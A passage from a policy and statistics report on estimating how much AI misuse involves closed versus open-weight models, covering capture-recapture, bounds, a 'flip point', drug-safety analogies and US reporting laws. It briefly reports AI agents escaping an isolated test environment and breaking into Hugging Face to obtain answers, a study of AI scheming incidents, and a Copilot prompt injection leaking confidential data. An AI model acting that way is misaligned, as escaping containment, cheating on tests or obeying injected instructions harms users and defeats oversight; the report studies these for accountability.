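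Overlaps between a provider's records and those of attack investigators are more promising. Nimmo and colleagues linked one group of ChatGPT accounts to hackers whom the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had tracked. In at least one case, phishing messages reportedly came from the same email address used to open a ChatGPT account. A shared address is a far better basis for matching than a similar style of attack. But the provider's records still cover only users of a closed model.

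### Outside lists for open-weight misuse

To estimate open-weight misuse, an analyst would need at least two lists of cases that record which model was used and can include self-hosted models. Neither list could depend on a provider's logs.

Synthetic child sexual abuse material is probably the best candidate. A hotline could list the files it finds online, and police could list the files they find on seized devices. Hashes would match identical files, and some files contain data that identifies the model. The analyst would have to remove files that the hotline and the police had passed to each other. For hacking, one list could come from malware samples and the other from investigations of break-ins. Google has information from both Mandiant's investigations and Gemini, but these could serve as separate lists only if its reports stated which source each case came from.

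Even good outside lists would miss offenders who share nothing and never attract police attention. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses a similar problem, because its data contain only incidents that at least one reporting system recorded. It estimates missing incidents and missing deaths separately because incidents differ in size. Estimates of AI misuse also need to separate the number of cases from their size, since one self-hosted case could involve a single image or many thousands.

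Where analysts suspect that lists are related but don't know how strongly, they can calculate a range. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this by setting limits on the dependence. In the example with lists of 40 and 30, independence implies 136 missing cases. If being on one list could raise the odds of being on the other by a factor of up to three, there could be up to 3 × 136 = 408 missing cases, and the total would be between 200 and 472. This range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure of 200, but analysts still have to justify the limit of three.

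### The record as a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases as a "hard lower bound" on harm, since there can't be less harm than people have recorded. This holds if the entries are true, distinct and correctly classified. But the AI Incident Database doesn't adjudicate every allegation, and AIM recorded crimes on exposed Ollama servers when Reuters had said only that such crimes were possible. Amazon retracted more than a million reports to NCMEC, which shows how far an unchecked count can exceed the true number.

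A lower bound also applies only to what the database counts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers failures of AI agents, gives a malware campaign one record however many victims it has. A thousand such records would mean at least a thousand events, but could greatly understate the number of people harmed.

Lower bounds can show that a type of misuse exists and give a minimum number of cases, but they can't show which kind of model accounts for more of it. If there are at least 15 closed-model cases and at least 7 open-weight ones, the true numbers could be 15 closed-model and 7,000 open-weight cases, or 15,000 and 7.

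### Bounds that assume almost nothing

The range narrows if the analyst knows what proportion of cases is unrecorded. Suppose 90% of all cases are unrecorded, and closed models account for 68% of the recorded ones. Recorded closed-model cases are then 6.8% of all cases. The closed share of all cases would be 6.8% if every unrecorded case involved an open-weight model, and 96.8% (6.8% + 90%) if every unrecorded case involved a closed model.

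These are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, and they require no assumptions about the missing cases. The distance between the two limits always equals the proportion of missing cases, so a more precise figure than 68% would hardly help. The record alone would be enough to establish that closed models account for most misuse only if no more than about 26% of cases were missing. In the earlier invented example, about 22 of the 4,000 true cases were in the record with a named model, so more than 99% were missing.

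These bounds are mainly useful for showing that the answer depends on assumptions about unrecorded cases. To narrow the range, an analyst has to make and defend such an assumption.

### The flip point

A limit on the inclusion ratio is probably the easiest assumption to defend, because evidence about logs, publication and outside investigators bears on it directly. If *s* is the closed share of recorded cases and *r* is the inclusion ratio, the identity for recorded odds gives

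true closed share = *s* / (*s* + *r* × (1 − *s*))

If closed models account for 68% of recorded cases, and their cases are as likely to be recorded as those involving open-weight models, their true share is also 68%. If their cases are 10 times as likely to be recorded, their true share is about 17.5%. Anyone confident that closed-model cases are between 1 and 10 times as likely to be recorded can therefore rule out a true closed share of 90%, but cannot tell which kind of model accounts for most cases.

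Open-weight models account for most of the misuse if closed-model cases are more than about 2.1 times as likely as open-weight cases to enter the record. If the ratio is lower, closed models do. This threshold is the ratio of closed-model to open-weight cases in the record, 68 / 32.

The flip point is the most useful number to report because it needs no estimate of how many cases are missing. Two people who disagree about the inclusion ratio can use it to check whether their disagreement affects the conclusion. If one thinks the ratio is 4 and the other thinks it is 8, both conclude that most misuse involves open-weight models. If their estimates are 1.5 and 3, they reach opposite conclusions, and they need better evidence on detection and publication, not a larger database, to resolve the dispute.

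In the small count of AI Incident Database entries, providers' reports appeared to roughly double the number of closed-model entries. If that were the only bias, the inclusion ratio would be about 2. Closed models' true share in the invented record would then be 51 or 52%, too close to half to tell which type of model accounts for more cases.

Analysts should also report the uncertainty in the flip point. With only 22 named cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.9 to 5.

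Analysts can also use a flip point to test whether people misuse closed models more often per unit of use, by dividing the recorded odds by the odds of use. If closed models handled 80% of use, the odds of use would be 4 to 1, and the new flip point would be 2.1 / 4, or about 0.5. Closed models would then have the higher misuse rate only if open-weight cases were at least about twice as likely to be recorded as closed-model cases. Analysts should give this result for several measures of use.

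### Why the E-value is a poor fit

In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) ask whether failures are more likely to cause harm in more highly automated AI systems. They warn that incident databases over-represent highly visible events, and suggest using Manski bounds together with the E-value as another measure of how robust a finding from such data is.

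Epidemiologists developed the E-value for confounding, where a hidden third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome. In a comparison of AI models, the hidden factor might be skill, if skilled offenders prefer open-weight models and also do more damage. For an observed risk ratio *RR*, the E-value is

*RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

The E-value is the minimum strength that an unmeasured factor's links with both exposure and outcome must have to explain the whole result. If people use closed and open-weight models equally, recorded odds of 2.1 mean that one recorded misuse rate is 2.1 times the other. The E-value is then about 3.6.

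Providers keep logs of closed models but not of self-hosted ones, so the kind of model directly affects whether a case is recorded. This bias doesn't require the two links through a hidden factor that the E-value assumes. An inclusion ratio of 2.1 is enough to explain the whole difference. An analyst who reported only the E-value might dismiss a threefold bias as too weak, although it would mean that the true closed share was about 41% rather than the recorded 68%.

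Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, developed measures for selection bias that are separate from the E-value, which VanderWeele had helped create. The results from these measures vary considerably with how selection works, as the table shows for a risk ratio of 2.1.

| How selection works | Factors that must be strong enough | Minimum strength of each |
|---|---|---|
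| No special assumptions about direction | 4 | 2.3 |
| Everyone selected shares the trait that causes the bias | 2 | 1.4 |
| Selected people have a higher risk, whether exposed or not | 2 | 3.6 |
| Shared trait and higher risk | 1 | 2.1 |

Only the third row uses the E-value's formula. The figure in the last row and the flip point both equal the observed ratio. The minimum strengths apply when all the factors in a row are equally strong. *SelectionBias* (2023), a paper on software for such bounds, explains this convention. If one factor is weaker, another must be stronger.

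Even the measures designed for selection bias don't fit incident databases well. They start from a study population that includes people with and without the outcome. Every entry in an incident database is an incident, so the risk within the database is 100% for any model, and the risk ratio is always 1. Most of these measures also require selection to be unrelated to the outcome once the analyst accounts for the exposure and the hidden factor, but an incident database includes cases because of their outcome.

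The E-value could still help answer Srivastava and Sah's question if someone first obtained data on systems that had caused no harm. They list such data among their requirements and leave the empirical work to others. The flip point is simpler and more relevant for comparing closed and open-weight models in the existing records.

### Drug safety: comparing the mix of reports

Drug regulators rely heavily on voluntary reports of suspected side effects. They often don't know how many people took a drug, or how many cases doctors never reported. One solution is to use disproportionality ratios, which compare the mix of side effects reported for one drug with the mix for others. If liver damage makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports, the regulator investigates.

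The same calculation works for AI misuse. Suppose that the 22 cases in the invented record divide as follows.

| | Hacking | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 12 | 3 |
| Open-weight | 2 | 5 |

Closed models have 4 hacking cases for every deepfake case, and open-weight models have 0.4, so the reporting odds ratio is 10. Calculating this ratio doesn't require an exposure figure, and a general tendency to record closed-model cases more often cancels out.

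The disproportionality ratio is misleading if the tendency to record closed-model cases more often than open-weight ones differs between harms. Suppose closed-model cases are 20 times as likely as open-weight ones to be recorded for hacking, where providers find most cases, but only twice as likely for deepfakes, where victims complain. The true odds ratio is then 10 / (20 / 2) = 1, so hacking is no more typical of closed models than of open-weight ones. Because such differences are likely in practice, the ratio is a reason to investigate a difference, as it is in drug safety, and not an estimate of its size. Separate flip points for each harm are safer, and in this table they are 6 for hacking and 0.6 for deepfakes.

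### Drug safety: uneven diagnosis and publicity

A dispute about oestrogen therapy shows how hard it can be to correct for detection bias. In 1978, Horwitz and Feinstein argued that doctors were more likely to discover endometrial cancer in women who took oestrogen. A conventional comparison gave an odds ratio of 11.98, which fell to 2.30 when they compared only women who had had a diagnostic procedure. As Smith and VanderWeele recount, later work showed that this selection introduced its own bias. Oestrogen and cancer could both cause the symptoms that led to a procedure, so women in the sample who didn't take oestrogen were unusually likely to have cancer.

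Police examinations of seized devices could also overrepresent closed models. An examiner can look for traces of both closed and self-hosted models, but police may have seized a device because an AI company reported its owner, and those devices will more often contain evidence of closed models. Analysts should therefore separate devices seized after a company's tip from those seized for other reasons.

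Publicity is another long-standing problem in drug safety, since a warning about a side effect can prompt more doctors and patients to report it. Researchers can check for this by comparing the number of reports with a measure of public attention. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) made this comparison for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers didn't intend. The study examined transcripts shared on X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold.

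After adjusting for growth in discussion, reports of scheming still rose by a factor of about 2.9. Growing use of AI agents could explain part of this increase, as could people posting screenshots more often. The same comparison would work for misuse, but researchers would need to measure attention to closed and open-weight models separately, because a scandal about one chatbot may lead journalists to look for more cases involving it.

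### Crime statistics: victims and hidden populations

Police counts omit crimes that nobody reports, so criminologists also use victim surveys. These ask a sample of the public about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. Comparing the two sources gives an estimate of the proportion of crimes reported.

Very few fraud victims appear to report it. If fewer than 5% do, as research cited by Mengesha and colleagues suggests, the roughly 4,400 complaints of AI investment fraud that the FBI received in 2025 imply at least 88,000 victims. This figure is rough because people who lose their savings may be more likely to complain than people who lose fifty dollars, and some victims don't realise that a scammer used AI.

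Victim surveys could improve estimates of how common AI fraud is, but they wouldn't help much in estimating how much of it involves closed or open-weight models, since victims rarely know which model a scammer used. Surveys also miss harms without an identifiable victim, such as early work on a biological weapon.

Researchers have used capture-recapture with several lists to estimate the extent of crimes whose victims are hard to survey. *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) revisits an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery in the UK. Silverman had based it on six lists, and the government published it as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. A small proportion of the possible models produced rather different estimates. Even with six lists, which is more than anyone has for AI misuse, the result depended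 on assumptions about how the lists were related.

*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) suggests testing the method on subsets of the data whose true size is known. An AI company could similarly take its full internal list of confirmed cases, see which of them also appear on two outside lists, and check whether the overlap between those lists correctly predicts the number of cases on its own. If the method failed on these closed-model cases, there would be little reason to trust it on self-hosted ones.

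### Which method to use

With the current public records, analysts should start with the flip point for each type of harm and report the uncertainty due to the number of cases. They should include entries that don't name the model, and show how the result changes if all of these involved closed models and if all involved open-weight ones. They should not use capture-recapture until suitable outside lists are available.

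| Question | Method | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Has this misuse happened at least a certain number of times? | Lower bound from the record | Verified entries without duplicates |
| How much misuse of its own model has a provider missed? | Capture-recapture | An independent outside list that names the model |
| How much self-hosted misuse is there? | Capture-recapture with outside lists only | Two such lists that can both include self-hosted cases |
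| Do closed models account for most misuse? | Flip point | Evidence on the inclusion ratio |
| Is a harm unusually common with one kind of model? | Disproportionality ratio | A similar inclusion ratio for each harm |
| Did publicity cause a rise in reports? | Comparison with a measure of attention | Separate measures for closed and open-weight models |
| How many victims never complained? | Victim survey | Victims who know that the harm occurred |
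| Could a hidden factor explain a link between a type of system and harm? | E-value | Data on systems that caused no harm |

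## Reporting laws and record formats that would reduce the bias

Several methods for correcting the record need information that AI companies, hosts and the police hold but don't publish. Reporting laws could make some of it available, as could better forms for the cases that people already report.

### What the laws require

Three US states have passed similar laws on incident reporting. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

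According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share one core template. They apply to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the state laws with the EU's rules, which Mengesha and colleagues summarise, and China's, which Wei and Heim cover in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

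| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
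| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | No known duty to publish individual reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | No duty to publish |
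| China's 2023 rules | Providers of generative AI services | Illegal content | The government | Reports go only to the authorities |

*New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026) gives the Illinois deadline. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, while its rules for high-risk systems apply later. A code of practice details the duties for general-purpose models, and its third draft committed companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse the root cause.

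The state laws cover very little misuse. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the other two states use the same definition. The kind most relevant to misuse is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The definition therefore excludes fraud by people who closely supervise the model, regardless of the amount stolen.

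Hardly any case in the threat reports would qualify. For example, when Anthropic blocked scientists whose requests could have supported biological weapons, the work had not yet hurt anyone.

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), even the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was arguably not reportable. During an internal hacking test, the agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual injury or massive damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, which would be hard to establish here. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need the details of an incident to decide whether it qualifies, but those details are supposed to come from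 the report.

### What the duties add to the public record

The state duties fall mainly on companies that already see the most misuse. If those companies had to publish more cases, the record would become more complete, but comparisons with open-weight models could become more misleading. In the invented example with 15 closed-model cases and 7 open-weight ones, suppose a new law adds ten closed-model cases and no others. The closed share of the record rises from 68% to 78% and the inclusion ratio from 6.3 to about 10.5, although the true closed share is still 25%. Analysts could correct for this if each entry showed whether the case was reported because of a legal duty.

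The state laws will probably add few cases to the public record, because the reports are confidential. California exempts them from its Public Records Act, and New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, has a similar exemption. The yearly summaries will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so incident databases can't use them to add individual cases.

The summaries could still help if they divided incidents by how people ran the model. But California's form only has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, and New York's has the same four items. New York's new office can add reporting and publication requirements without another law, however, so it could ask for the model's name and whether the model was self-hosted.

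Members of the public can also report critical incidents. California takes their reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. These reports could be valuable for self-hosted models, since a victim or security researcher may be the only person who knows about a case. But in both California and New York, officials must review developers' reports, while reviewing the public's is optional. The yearly summaries cover only reviewed incidents, so if staff are short of time, the summaries will probably omit most reports about self-hosted models.

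### Developers who have no logs

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. An open-weight developer can discover very little about self-hosted use, so a year without reports from it is very weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

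New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, acknowledged the problem when she signed the first version of the RAISE Act. In her memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she wrote that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The reporting section of the final law has no such provision, but it does not prevent developers from describing those limits. Regulators should encourage them to do so, because a field marked "unknown" is more informative than a blank one.

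A realistic reporting duty would cover the misuse a developer can see. DeepSeek, for example, could report misuse of its own chatbot. Developers can also take tips from victims, hosts and the police, and SB 53 already requires frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring public hosting sites for altered models and embedding watermarks or fingerprints that let investigators trace an altered model to its source. They acknowledge that such signals are harder to maintain once the weights are public.

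They also suggest inferring how people misuse open-weight models from the abuse of comparable closed ones. This may help a developer anticipate attacks, but it can't correct the bias in public records, because it assumes that the two groups of offenders behave alike.

A duty to monitor all use would amount to a ban on open release, because a developer could comply only by not releasing the weights. Some people would welcome such a ban, but lawmakers should debate it openly rather than introduce it through a reporting requirement.

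### The case for reporting duties

Confidential reports can make people safer even if they leave the public record unchanged. California's legislature argued that voluntary disclosure was inconsistent across developers and that the government needs prompt warning of serious risks. Five of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had published no misuse reports, which supports the first point.

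There is also some evidence that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research on US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because they deterred careless practices. The same research found that in states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies exploited the gap by not reporting breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints fell by 13.1%.

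Compulsory reports can also make up most of a database. By one estimate, manufacturers file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, because the law requires them to. A database of AI misuse built the same way would be much larger than today's, but it would mostly contain the misuse that developers can detect.

Other provisions in the state laws make it riskier for a company to conceal a serious case. California protects employees who disclose grave dangers and prohibits developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's legislature also recognised that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might later require legislation too.

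Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold so that companies report unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failures of safety measures. Such a law would cover many more of the cases now found only in voluntary threat reports. If the public could see the results, it could also reduce the differences between closed-model companies that publish those reports and companies that don't.

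### Designs for wider reporting

Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant to help an industry learn from those meant to hold companies accountable. One system can rarely do both well, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that may fine them.

The most admired system for learning from incident reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The US aviation regulator had NASA run it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But a similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, so they may respond more like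 the railway companies.

A confidential reporting channel could let staff who investigate AI misuse at developers and hosts disclose cases that their employers chose not to publish. However, more of these staff probably work on closed models than on open-weight ones, so the channel could increase closed models' share of recorded cases.

Reports of near misses would have a similar effect. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and such reports help prevent accidents. In AI, a provider can log every harmful request that its model refuses, while usually only the offender has a record of a failed attempt on a self-hosted model. A database that accepted refused requests should therefore count them separately from completed misuse.

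Lawmakers could capture more misuse of hosted open-weight models by placing the reporting duty on whoever runs a model instead of whoever trained it. China's rules already do this by applying to service providers, which must also give users a way to report problems. Hosts know which model a customer used. But, as with reports to NCMEC, a duty to report known cases gives hosts little reason to look for unknown ones.

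Victims and the police are the most promising sources on self-hosted models, because they learn of misuse through the harm it causes. But victims are unlikely to contact the developer. In a European Commission poll on faulty products, 81% of consumers who reported a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Fraud victims will presumably go to their bank or the platform where they met the scammer. These companies could forward suspicious recordings or images to specialists, who might be able to identify the model.

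Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres all contribute to the reporting system for pesticides, and local bodies pass information to national ones. Police forces could contribute to a similar system for AI misuse by recording which models and chatbot accounts they find on seized devices.

Researchers could also study usage data themselves. Strauss and colleagues propose structured access to companies' logs and other operating data, and argue that standard monitoring software makes this increasingly practical. Companies would probably need legal protection, because the data could expose them to lawsuits. Access to a gateway such as OpenRouter would let researchers check closed and hosted open-weight models with the same classifier.

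| Design | Cases it could add | Cases it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential channel for staff | Misuse that developers or hosts found but did not publish | Most self-hosted misuse |
| Duty on hosts | Misuse of hosted open-weight models | Self-hosted misuse, and whatever hosts don't look for |
| Reports from victims and police | Misuse with a victim or suspect, on any model | Cases in which nobody can identify the model |
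| Researchers' access to usage data | Misuse that companies overlooked | Self-hosted misuse, and use that leaves no logs |

The rows complement one another. In aviation, one study estimated that reports to the US regulator covered 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Reports of AI misuse are unlikely to reach that coverage soon, because fraud victims may not notice that AI was involved, whereas pilots usually notice when they hit a bird.

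### Fields for each record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information investigators need to explain why an AI agent caused harm, including activity logs, system documentation, and details of the tools the agent used. Public accounts rarely contain all of this. For example, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that allowed hidden instructions in a malicious email to extract confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

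Comparing closed and open-weight misuse takes much less information, and six fields would cover most of it. The most important item from the list is the exact model and version, which Ezell and colleagues want in every incident report. The table shows the six fields for AIID incident 939, the surveillance tool that OpenAI discovered because people working on it used ChatGPT.

| Field | Entry for incident 939 |
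|---|---|
| Source of discovery | The provider, OpenAI, through activity on ChatGPT |
| Each model and what it did | ChatGPT analysed documents, wrote sales pitches and debugged code; Llama is believed to have run the surveillance |
| Confidence in the identification | ChatGPT: confirmed by its provider. Llama: probable |
| How the operators ran the model | ChatGPT: on OpenAI's service. Llama: unknown |
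| Selection rule | OpenAI chose to publish the case; it is not from a random sample |
| Overlap with other reports | Six reports, at least one of which repeats OpenAI's findings |

An analyst with this entry can apply any of the rules for counting mixed cases, and readers can see how that choice affects the count. Readers can also see that the Llama part was discovered through ChatGPT and that the six reports are not six independent sources.

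Editors would need a common scale for how confident they are about which model was used. "Confirmed" could mean that logs, a seized device or a reliable watermark identify the model, "probable" that other technical evidence identifies it, and "alleged" that the identification relies only on someone's claim. The form must also accept "unknown", or people will guess and probably choose a well-known model. A crude field can cause a lot of confusion, as NCMEC's single checkbox for generative AI did.

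These fields would add little work for threat reports. A company knows how it found a case and why it chose to publish it, and a database editor could copy the selection rule into every entry from the same report. Overlaps are harder to record because companies give the same group different names. A shared code for each group would help, as would a note when a tip from one company started another's investigation. Analysts need both before they can use capture-recapture.

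### Figures that threat reports should add

Better entries still don't show how many cases are missing. To show that, threat reports need to state how much activity the company reviewed and how much misuse it found.

| Figure | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Accounts reviewed, and how the company chose them | An estimate of the misuse it missed, if it chose some at random |
| Accounts banned, by type of misuse | A count of hackers, say, without people who only broke regional rules |
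| Cases confirmed and cases published | The publication rate |
| Changes in detection, with dates | A fairer comparison between years |
| Volume of use, in users, requests and tokens | Misuse per unit of use |

Changes in detection and volume of use can reverse a trend. In an invented example, a company bans 1,000 accounts for fraud in one year and 1,800 in the next, while conversations on its service grow from 1 billion to 1.5 billion. Bans per million conversations rise 20%, from 1.0 to 1.2. But if 600 of the second year's bans depended on a new classifier, the older tools caught only 1,200 accounts, or 0.8 per million, a 20% fall from the first year. The lower figure is also imperfect, since fraudsters may have learned to evade the older tools.

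The number of accounts a company reviews means little if it reviews only suspicious ones. Suppose it also reviews 10,000 accounts chosen at random from 100 million active ones and finds five misusing the model. That implies about 50,000 such accounts on the whole service. If the company banned 25,000 others during the year, it caught roughly a third of the total. With only five cases in the sample, the true share could be from about 18% to 61%, but even this range would be more informative than a list of bans. The estimate also assumes that reviewers recognise misuse when they see it.

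Hosts could publish the same figures for each open-weight model they run. Nobody can publish them for self-hosted models, so comparing closed and open-weight models would still require outside evidence. But with good figures for closed and hosted models, self-hosted use would be the only large unknown.

### Privacy, secrecy and burden

The random review raises the clearest privacy problem. Nearly all of the 10,000 accounts would belong to innocent people, and staff would have to read some of their conversations. A company could remove names first and use an automatic check to reduce how much staff read, but the check might miss the same cases as the company's ordinary tools. Published figures need not include any user's text.

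Investigating individual cases requires more data. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a limited period, and longer if an incident needs investigation. They suggest leaving sensitive parts out of the incident report and giving investigators fuller records on request. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible when a company doesn't retain a customer's data, and suggest restricting which customers can have their data excluded from retention.

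Self-hosted models are harder to cover with reporting rules. Tse and colleagues list private and offline use among the benefits of open weights, which let a hospital, for example, keep sensitive data on its own premises. Software that reported every prompt to the developer would remove that benefit, and offenders would disable it.

Secrecy is sometimes justified too. California's legislature defended exempting incident reports from public records law on the grounds that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies also want to keep their detection methods from offenders, but most of the proposed fields reveal little about those methods. An entry such as "the provider found it" doesn't disclose which signal identified the offender, and a company could publish the date of a change in detection without explaining the change. If the source of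 discovery is itself sensitive, as with a police informant, the company could withhold it until the case is over.

Reports are hard to anonymize when few developers have to file them. If only one large company releases open-weight frontier models, a summary that lists open-weight incidents separately effectively identifies it. Agencies could combine several years of data or give figures as broad ranges, though this would make the figures less useful.

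Fear of lawsuits may deter reporting more than paperwork does. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that expect to be sued may also keep fewer records. Legal protection for the reports would reduce this problem, and companies could still be held liable for the harm.

Duplicate requirements add to the burden. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlapped. Requirements for reporting AI incidents could come to overlap too. A large developer can employ people to handle several deadlines, but a small host may stop offering a model instead, and some of its users might then host the model themselves. Lighter duties for small hosts would therefore be sensible, with a short form and a deadline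 of weeks for anything that isn't an emergency.

A federal law could replace some of the state forms. Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) described a draft that would override state AI laws. Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects the varied state laws to outlast the midterm elections but considers a federal standard possible. California can already accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if the state receives no report. New York can do so too, but developers must send it copies. If Congress creates one national form that omits which model was involved and how people ran it, the states may lose their best chance to collect that information.
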